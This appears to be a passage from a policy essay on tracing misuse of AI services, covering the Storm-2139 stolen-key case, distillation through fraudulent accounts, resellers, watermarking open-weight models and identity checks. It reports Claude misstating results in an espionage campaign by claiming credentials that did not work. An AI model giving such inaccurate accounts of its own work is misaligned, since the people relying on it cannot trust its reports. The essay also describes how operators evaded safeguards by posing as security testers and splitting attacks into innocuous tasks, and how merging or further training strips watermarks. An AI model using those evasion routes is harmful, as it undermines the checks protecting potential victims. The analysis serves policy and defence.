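### Who can examine OpenAI's decision

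Until recently, outsiders had to judge OpenAI's decision without seeing the conversations. When British Columbia announced its lawsuit, its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the chat logs in the court files to be made public on December 8, with narrow exceptions. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's investigation as reasons to keep the logs secret. The judge noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

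Conversations about weapons and explosives stay secret for now, and IT之家 reports limited redactions to protect living people. The judge refused to remove possible sexual content because, in her view, ChatGPT's responses to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems were central to the case.

The order lets the public compare both sides' claims with what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote. It also shows that a user's most private conversations can become public after their death because of a lawsuit they had no part in. The redactions matter most for the people she wrote about, because they didn't choose to share anything with a chatbot.

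The province's privacy commissioner is investigating too, and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The dispute will test how far a provincial regulator can investigate how a foreign company handles its users' data.

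National legislation could make such scrutiny routine. Canada's proposed Online Harms Act died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes describe Canada as the only G7 country with neither an online harms law nor a digital safety regulator. They want a revised Act to cover consumer chatbots and to require risk assessments, published plans to reduce risks, age-appropriate design and independent enforcement.

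Owen and Hayes warn against starting with a duty to report users, arguing that it would raise problems of privacy and constitutional rights without addressing how companies design their chatbots. But Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge showed the risks of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats.

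Owen and Hayes have the better starting point. A company that faced penalties for missing a threat, but none for reporting a harmless user, would have an incentive to refer doubtful cases. Requiring companies to publish the outcomes of their referrals would help lawmakers set a sensible threshold. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027, but it hasn't committed to revealing how many of its referrals led police to dangerous people and how many to harmless ones.

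## Investigations of organised misuse

The Tumbler Ridge attacker used two ChatGPT accounts. Organised groups may use thousands, often with stolen credentials or false names, so finding the account behind the misuse may reveal little about who was responsible. Microsoft and Anthropic have published detailed reports on three investigations into such groups, but only Microsoft's report names individuals.

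### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. An API key is a secret string that a customer's software sends with each request so the provider knows which account to charge. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites and used them on the Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's records therefore led to the customers whose keys had been stolen.

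The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, also sold access to others. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Sues Group for Creating Tools to Bypass Azure AI Security* (2025) mentions reverse proxies among the group's tools. These are relay servers that can forward a buyer's request with a stolen key. The provider then sees the relay's address and the key owner's account, but nothing that directly identifies the buyer.

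In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia. American courts allow such suits and can let the claimant demand records from other companies to identify the defendants. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website essential to the operation, which disrupted the group's sales before Microsoft had publicly identified anyone.

The seizure and the release of the court papers in January 2025 turned some members against each other. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reproduces posts speculating about who the John Does were. One post claimed that a member known as "Fiz" had leaked a first name on two coding sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile with that name. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One email described a proxy with more than 3,500 users.

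In February 2025, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam as the main developers. It had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad. According to Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use of Its Generative AI Services*, the civil claims include computer fraud and racketeering, and the complaint alleges that the defendants generated thousands of harmful images.

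Microsoft says its first court filing helped it learn more about the group, but doesn't explain how it identified each person. The published clues would be weak on their own. Someone who emails the lawyers to blame a rival has a motive to lie, and a matching first name could belong to somebody else. Microsoft may well hold better evidence, and a lawsuit at least gives the people it names a chance to challenge it.

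### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic investigated distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

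That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy customer. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts were sending similar prompts aimed at the same few abilities, such as coding and using software tools. It then linked the accounts and attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence".

| Company | Exchanges | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
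| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic traced some accounts to individual researchers using request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, but published no names. It doesn't specify which metadata it used, so outsiders can't judge how strong the matches were. A work email address, for example, would be much better evidence than a common username.

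The evidence from timing is weaker. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company copying the best available model would do that, but so might any large customer that wanted better answers.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Fortune (2026) asked where improper distillation ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint about access is easier to assess than its complaint about training, because the company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China and its terms prohibit fraudulent accounts.

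To get around the restriction, the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, so an investigator who links an account to a reseller still has to work out which customer sent each prompt.

The copying continued despite publicity and bans. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused the same three companies again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, more than nine times the total for all three companies in February. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

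Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had attributed everything in those accounts to Alibaba, it would have blamed Alibaba for the other companies' requests.

The September investigation also exposed the data of people who had never chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One request, from an engineer building an internal system for a Chinese state-owned company, contained passwords or other credentials from several firms. Xiaomi allegedly replayed conversations that included the names and contact details of hundreds of users. A provider investigating such accounts may read the private material of people who had no part in the misuse and don't know the provider has their data.

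### An espionage campaign without named suspects

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a series of intrusions that relied on Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. The attacks went on long enough to trigger detection.

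Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. The operators had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them.

The attackers' reliance on AI gave investigators a detailed record of the attacks. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and documented the systems it found and the data it took. The record presumably helped Anthropic work out whom to warn. But it needed checking, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work.

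The same automation probably made the operators harder to identify. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator needed only two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Someone who types so little leaves few clues, such as a distinctive writing style or a remark about a job. Investigators can also link custom malware to a known group, but these operators relied mainly on standard open-source tools.

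Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. It has published no evidence for this, such as network addresses, account details or similarities to known groups. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, more cautiously calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic may have withheld evidence to avoid helping the group hide better, but readers have to take the attribution on trust.

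Anthropic named no individuals. It alerted the authorities and affected organisations, and improved its detection of similar attacks.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Attackers have continued to use stolen keys since the Microsoft case. Anthropic's September report describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The activist's software rotated between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners.

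In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One suspected affiliate had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. Anthropic says that in every key theft it describes, the thieves took the keys from customers' systems, not its own.

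Resellers often open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, then sell access in countries where Anthropic doesn't operate. One reseller account served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account's registration details could lead only to the reseller, though the application might contain clues to the researcher's identity.

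Buyers of discounted access can become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole their Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### How investigators identify organisations

Users often reveal in their prompts what they have tried to hide elsewhere. According to Anthropic, staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their locations with VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and roles to Claude, and asked it to work on documents with official branding. Anthropic then checked these details against public sources.

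Evidence from outside the AI service can also connect accounts to an organisation. Anthropic linked about 70 fake news sites to one Claude account through their shared hosting, and traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Nearly identical articles published within three minutes of each other had exposed the sites. In a Kenyan case, OpenAI provided the lead after seeing a banned user return to its own service.

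OpenAI's recent investigations show that naming an organisation can harm innocent people. In October 2026, it banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI believes the centre's local employees probably didn't know they were working for a Russian operation (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). An August case involved a cluster of Russian accounts promoting a think tank. Some researchers associated with the think tank say the affiliation was false (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

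Other recent reports are mainly about stopping the activity. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI banned accounts used for romance and investment scams in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. Anthropic notes that earlier in 2026 Google published a tracker of distillation attacks.

### What the investigations led to

The table counts the outcomes of the three main investigations and of the 43 cases in Anthropic's September report that did not involve scams. An organisation counts as named if the company publicly linked the activity to a specific business, agency or known group, even tentatively. A country or the investigator's own label, such as GTG-1002, does not count.

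| Investigation | Cases | Accounts closed or activity disrupted | Organisation named | Person named | Prosecution reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Storm-2139 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (four people) | Referrals in preparation |
| Anthropic, espionage, November 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, distillation, February 2026 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, September 2026: cyberattacks | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
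| Influence campaigns | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distillation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **48** | **48** | **21** | **1** | **0** |

The companies named an organisation in 21 of the 48 cases, including all 10 distillation cases. Among the other 38 cases, they named one in 11. Large companies may be easier to recognise because they send so much traffic, but Anthropic also has a commercial reason to expose rivals.

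Investigators may identify people without naming them publicly. Anthropic worked out that two members of a Chinese hacking group were undergraduates, and knew about one student's internship and job interviews, but it didn't publish their names. In the biology cases, it also withheld the names of institutions and countries. It said the people involved were working scientists whom it wasn't accusing of intending harm, and that identifying them could put them in danger. This restraint is sensible, because the same research could help develop a vaccine or make a virus more dangerous.

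The zeros for prosecutions cover only what the companies had reported when they published, and police may have acted later or may still be investigating. But prosecution is likely to be much harder here than in the American abuse imagery cases, where police could search a suspect's home. Many of these operators live in countries that are unlikely to extradite them, and some appear to work for their governments.

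### Whether outsiders can check the findings

Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse, so they can't show how often its investigations succeed. The published reports could look the same even if investigators gave up on a hundred cases for every one they solved. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the team attributes misuse "where the evidence allows", but doesn't say how often that is.

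Influence campaigns are the easiest cases to check because their output is public. All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian campaign in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. But in the distillation cases, almost all the evidence is in Anthropic's logs. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused in February, and it used the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports. Its findings may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to want an independent check. An outside investigator could examine the records confidentially, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish its customers' conversations.

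### Why banned groups return

In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave covert access to Claude to virologists, some of whom were planning to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The operator returned within days and was using new accounts under new identities within weeks. A Bangladeshi fake-news producer rotated through 29 accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

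Microsoft acknowledges that disrupting cybercrime is often "continuous, not one-and-done". Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can ban them together, and may demand identification from users it suspects. Attribution can therefore help a provider even if no one is prosecuted.

But closing accounts can't undo what a group has already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to develop a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop it further, but the system can keep working because it runs on AI models installed on local computers.

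## Open-weight models

A downloaded model, like the ones behind the surveillance system in Mali, runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing to the developer. The developer has no account for the user and no log of their prompts, and it can't suspend the copy or replace it with a safer version.

Running an open-weight model on one's own device protects innocent users' privacy better than any retention policy could. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without any signal. No company has a record of that request that could be stolen or subpoenaed, and the same is true when someone uses a local model to make abusive images at home.

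### Local and rented copies

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own computers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A host has an account for each customer, receives every prompt and can refuse service, so if it keeps logs, it can trace misuse much as OpenAI can.

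Customers can also rent an empty server from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The table compares the records in each case.

| Where the model runs | Account records | Prompts and outputs | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own computer | None | On the user's disk, if saved | Nobody |
| A rented server | Cloud company has payment details, network addresses and times | On the rented server, if saved; the cloud company doesn't normally read them | Cloud company |
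| A host's service | Host has them | Host has them, if it keeps logs | Host |

The strongest open-weight models are hard to run at home. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they take up about 550 gigabytes of memory, while a gaming graphics card typically has 8 to 32 gigabytes. Most people who want to use a model of that size have to rent hardware, which creates records again. Smaller language models and many image generators run on an ordinary gaming computer.

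Running a model locally removes only the link between the model and an account. Someone who publishes the results still needs an account on a website, and police who search the home may find the model, prompts and images on a disk. The reported clues in the Hernandez case would have been the same if he had used a local model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

How much misuse can move to downloaded models depends partly on how capable they are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far they trail closed models by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the gap averaged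 four months from January to May.

The gap seems somewhat larger for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. That put it four to seven months behind, while earlier open-weight models were six to ten months behind. Using a different measure, Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that its successor, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind.

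These gaps delay misuse but don't prevent it. If the cyber gap stays the same, an attack that only the best closed model can help with in December 2026 will be possible with a downloaded model by about mid-2027. Providers' logs would then no longer be enough to trace everyone who can carry it out. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that the safeguards in open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access. The gap hardly matters for fake bank warnings and nude images, since downloadable models are already good enough.

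### Watermarks trained into the weights

Anyone who runs a downloaded model controls the software that picks each token and can leave out the watermark, so researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model's weights.

The most common method, watermark distillation, uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" follows a watermarking rule, and the developer trains the "student" to imitate it. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, use the green-list rule, with a secret quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. Their setting multiplies the odds of a green token by about 10. Suppose "big" has a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, and only "large" is green. The rule raises "large" to about 87%. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

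L = Σ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ)

qₜ is the teacher's set of probabilities for token t after the rule is applied, pₜ is the student's set, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. A well-trained student gives "large" a probability of about 87% without any special software, so its ordinary output carries the mark. In the experiments, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts found the mark in 98.7% of the student's English texts.

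Users often change a model after downloading it, which can damage its watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) identifies four common changes: storing the weights with fewer bits, deleting some weights, merging the model with others, and training it further. According to Scharff and colleagues, existing watermarks may survive mild compression but weaken sharply under stronger changes.

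In their own tests, after they trained marked models further on German or mathematics, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the new training and to 28–40% on other subjects.

Merging combines the weights of two models, for instance by averaging them, and people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. To make the mark survive this, Scharff and colleagues merge the student with the unmarked original at every training step:

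θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

Training merges the student's weights θ with the original's weights θ₀, using a randomly chosen share α, and then corrects the student until the merged model also imitates the teacher. This raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average, and by up to 51 with one merging method.

The improvement helps when people merge models for ordinary reasons, but someone who wants to erase the watermark can keep training the model. *OpenStamp* (2026) simulated this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 60 million tokens of web text. All the watermarks it tested became weaker, though its own held up best. By a rough calculation, that much training takes a few hours on one rented data-centre chip. Someone intent on misuse could also choose an older model that never had a watermark.

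Even a permanent mark couldn't show who used the model, because every copy carries the same one. Investigators can at least trace a closed model's mark to a company that may have logs, but anyone could have a copy of a downloadable model.

### A different fingerprint in each copy

A developer could make each downloaded copy slightly different. It could add a faint pattern, unique to each recipient, to millions of the weights. If a copy appeared online, the developer would subtract the original weights and check whose pattern remained. The developer could also train each copy to give a unique answer to a secret phrase, then use that phrase to identify a copy running behind someone's website without needing access to the file.

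A model can hold a far longer identifier than a text can. Even the 12,900-bit codeword that protects against two colluders would occupy only a tiny part of a model with billions of weights. Recipients could still damage the fingerprint by merging their copies and training the merged model further.

If a fingerprint survives in a leaked model, it can show whose copy was leaked. In January 2024, a compressed model from Mistral appeared online without permission. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it and that the copy was watermarked. He did not say whether the watermark had identified the customer. Even a clear match would not show whether the recipient had leaked the model or a thief had taken it.

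The fingerprint identifies the original recipient of the leaked copy, not the person who used it. If 50,000 people download the copy and one of them uses it for fraud, the fraudster's copy still carries the recipient's fingerprint, so treating the fingerprint as proof of use would accuse the wrong person.

Fingerprinting each copy of a model suits developers who share it confidentially with a few customers. Public releases usually allow people to pass copies on, so there is no leak to trace. Users also check for tampering by comparing a file's hash with the published one, which would be much harder if every copy were unique.

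### Registering downloads and keeping cloud records

A developer can require people to register before they download a model. Meta tried a strict version in 2023, when it gave the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. A copy was on public file-sharing networks about a week later.

Registration also produces a list that is too broad for finding a suspect. If a million people register and 100 of them misuse the model, 99.99% of the names belong to innocent people. The list could support a case against someone the police already suspect, but it would show only that the person had downloaded the model. A missing name would not clear a suspect, who could have got a copy from someone else. Registration would come too late for models already in circulation. Mozilla notes that the US government recently debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

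Cloud companies' records are more useful, especially if the attack comes from the rented server. The victim's logs then contain the server's address, which identifies the cloud company and, through its records, the customer. The proposed US rule would have required cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers. But if a fraudster uses the server only to write messages and sends them from elsewhere, the victim never sees the server's address. The cloud company could look for such use only by inspecting what its customers run, which would expose a great deal of lawful private work.

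### The intrusions at South Korean banks

From late September to early October 2026, an attacker broke into South Korean financial firms and stole customers' data. Shinhan Bank alone reported that about 25,000 people were affected. *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that by October 22, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 companies that exposed data on roughly 100,000 people. It isn't clear that one attacker was responsible for all the incidents.

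CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced infrastructure behind a campaign that used ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates penetration tests. ARTEX connects to outside models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). It isn't a model itself, so headlines about an open-source attack can be misleading.

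In this case ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used Claude Code, and in some sessions GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 generated its answers. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as saying the attacker "likely" reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so the main model probably ran on a company's computers rather than the attacker's.

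Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, gives the fullest account of how CrowdStrike traced the activity:

1. It linked all the attacks to one IP address.
2. The server at that address ran ARTEX and had an open folder containing Chinese instructions for Claude Code.
3. The instructions mentioned a second address, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held ARTEX settings and histories of Claude Code sessions.
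4. In one session, the user had entered personal details that CrowdStrike thought likely to belong to the attacker.

The details were for a CV as a security researcher. They included an age of 26 and a home in Guangdong province. But Lee (2026) points out in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* that the user had earlier given a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. People also exaggerate on CVs, and a hacker might plant a false identity.

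CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, but less confidence in the personal profile. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, reports that the company couldn't firmly link the profile's details to the attacker, and that nobody had named or charged a suspect as of October 8. Reuters called a phone number from CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter. He may have been lying, or he may have been a stranger whose number CrowdStrike had published.

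After the attacks, ARTEX's developer stopped publishing its code and the project's page came down, but this doesn't remove the copies people already have. On October 29, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second group using the tool, also with DeepSeek and another commercial model, though that campaign may have begun before the developer withdrew the code.

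### What an identity register would have added

*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that a register of AI users would have done no better than the open folders, because the attacker "was hiding behind nothing at all". This is right about how CrowdStrike found the chats but overstates what they established. Avis applies the "moderate confidence" rating to the suspect's identity, but the rating covered only language and motive, and the investigation lacked a verified name.

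A register could have supplied that name only if the attacker had personally passed an identity check. If the attacker bought access to DeepSeek through a reseller, DeepSeek's register would lead to the reseller, whose records might contain only a username and a payment. The attacker could also have borrowed someone's identity. South Korean police would also need foreign companies or governments to share the records.

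Investigators would also have to ask the right company. Claude Code can run on other companies' models, so a Claude Code session history doesn't by itself show that Anthropic received the prompts. Bot Mutiny notes that the model used in some of the sessions is unknown.

A register would therefore probably have added little to the first stage of this investigation, though it might have helped later by confirming or ruling out the person described in the CV. That is a reasonable argument for keeping records on customers who use powerful hacking tools, but a weak one for checking everyone who uses a chatbot.

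### Whether checks drive misusers to open models

Critics of identity checks argue that the checks will lead misusers to switch to models that nobody monitors. The surveillance system in Mali ran on local models, but this doesn't show that identity checks drove anyone to use them, because an intelligence service might prefer local models even without identity checks, to keep its targets secret.

Other cases show attackers staying with hosted services despite the risk. The groups that Anthropic banned often came back through new accounts. CloudSEK describes an operator who ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex alongside open-source agents, with every safety approval switched off. The operator also left a working folder open to the internet. The Korean attacker had access to models with downloadable weights, such as GLM-5.3, but apparently still used a hosted service.

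None of these cases compares what misusers did before and after a provider introduced a check, so they are weak evidence either way. They also cover only people whom investigators noticed. Someone who carefully runs a local model may never appear in a report, which makes hosted misuse look more common than it is.

The best reply to the critics is that less skilled and less careful offenders will mostly keep using whatever AI is easiest to use. The Korean case supports this. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that the attacker was relatively unskilled and, when asked what AI had made possible, answered "all of it." Someone who leaves chat histories on an open server is also unlikely to be careful about where a model runs. Many of the people in the abuse imagery cases also used ordinary apps and websites.

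An identity check can increase the number of misusers a provider traces even if it drives some of them to local models. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a hosted service and the provider can trace 20% of them. If an identity check drives 300 to local models but lets the provider trace 40% of the remaining 700, the number traced rises from 200 to 280. At that 40% rate, the number would fall below 200 only if more than 500 people left.

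The result changes if the most dangerous people leave. If each of the 300 who leave does ten times as much harm as each of the others, the provider traces people responsible for 20% of the total harm before the check and less than 8% after it. Those who leave must also use a weaker model for a few months, which matters for advanced cyberattacks but not for most scams. Checks therefore make more sense against common, careless misuse than against well-resourced groups, and a provider that introduces them will probably become unable to trace some of the people it most wants to find.

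## Deterrence and the effect on lawful users

Tracing could prevent misuse without any investigation if the expectation of being identified deters people from attempting it. The same expectation can also stop people from asking lawful questions about abortion, debt or terrorism.

### When the threat of a trace deters

Tracing can deter only people who know about it, think it will probably lead to them, and have no easy substitute for the service that can trace them. Economists often describe the decision with a simple rule based on Gary Becker's work from 1968. A person commits an offence if

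B > p × S

B is the benefit the person expects, p is the person's estimate of the probability of getting caught, and S is what the person would lose if caught. A scammer who expects to gain $500 and would lose $10,000 if caught goes ahead as long as p is below 5%.

Research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, although in this formula doubling either has the same effect. Tyler (2025), reviewing the literature, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Durlauf and Nagin found little evidence that harsher punishments deter strongly, but a great deal of evidence that more certain ones do. One likely reason is that getting caught has consequences whatever the sentence. A man who makes fake nude pictures of a colleague may lose his job and his friends as soon as the police call. Tracing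 more of the people who make such pictures would therefore probably deter more people than lengthening the sentences.

Because p is the offender's own estimate of the chance of being caught, a secret watermark or an unadvertised log can help catch people but can't deter them until arrests reveal it. Conversely, someone who wrongly thinks that Anthropic's watermark identifies the user's account may be deterred by it.

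However, offenders can test such beliefs. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, quoted by the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), notes that people's sense of the risk depends on their own success at avoiding arrest. Experienced offenders rate their chance of being caught lower than novices and people who have never offended do. If a provider closes an account and does nothing more, the owner may therefore learn that the only consequence of misuse is having to open another. This would fit the behavior of the banned groups that returned to Claude within days.

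### The missing evidence on AI misuse

No published study seems to have measured whether people misuse AI less once they learn that a provider can trace them, though researchers who design watermarks tend to assume they do. *CLaW* (2026), for example, proposes a watermark for tracing generated images. It lists reduced misuse among the expected benefits and naming the wrong person as a risk. Tests of a watermark's accuracy can't confirm that misuse will fall, because that depends on how people behave.

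Providers' counts of closed accounts are also weak evidence of deterrence. A count could fall because fewer people are misusing the service or because misusers have learned to hide, and it may rise simply because detection has improved.

The closest evidence on deterrence comes from an experiment on hackers. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues set up computers for intruders to break into and displayed a warning on some of them. The warning shortened intruders' stays, but it didn't make them leave immediately or reduce the number of break-ins. The intruders seem to have become more careful without giving up.

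An AI company could run a similar test when it refuses image requests. It could tell a random half of the users that it has logged their request, then compare how many in each half try again. Its records wouldn't show how many had gone to another service instead.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea tried something close to a universal identity check. According to Poynter (2012), which quotes TechCrunch, the country began requiring real names for comments on political websites in 2003. In 2007 it extended the rule to all sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors. It lowered the threshold to 100,000 a year later, after many people blamed online slander for a celebrity's suicide. Sites had to check commenters' resident registration numbers, roughly equivalent to US Social Security numbers. By 2012 the law covered nearly 150 websites.

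The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that the policy reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, a tiny change even if that means percentage points. Everyone knew about the law, so the first condition for deterrence held, but the third did not. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that abusive commenters moved to foreign news sites, which were exempt. Many probably also judged that the police would never pursue an insult, even with a name on file.

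The law may have discouraged other commenters more. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy*, a Korean study, found that the number of comments on the web portal Daum clearly fell in the short term. Suppose a site had 1,000 comments a day, 100 of them abusive, and the total fell to 700 while the abusive share stayed the same. The law would have removed 30 abusive comments and 270 others. This is only an illustration, because the two Korean findings come from different studies, but an indiscriminate deterrent would produce the same pattern of fewer comments overall and little change in the abusive share.

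The law also made sites collect names and numbers that thieves wanted. In July 2011, hackers allegedly stole the personal details of a reported 35 million people, in a country of about 50 million, from SK Communications, which ran the social network Cyworld and the portal Nate. Inside Privacy argues that the real-name rule made the breach worse. The following month, the government announced plans to drop the rule. A universal identity check on chatbot users would create the same kind of target, as the breaches at identity verification firms show.

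In August 2012, the eight judges of the Constitutional Court struck the law down. They held that it discouraged dissent by making people fear punishment, and found no proof that it had reduced libel or false rumours. They also considered anonymous speech valuable enough to protect strongly even if it has harmful side effects.

South Korea has not rejected all identity checks. For a time it kept a separate real-name rule for comments during election periods, and Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021) credits the end of that rule with improving the country's internet freedom. In 2022 the Constitutional Court voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*. The distinction is also relevant to AI companies, because a check on one kind of service leaves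 people far more places to speak than a check on every large website does.

### Crime with and without retained records

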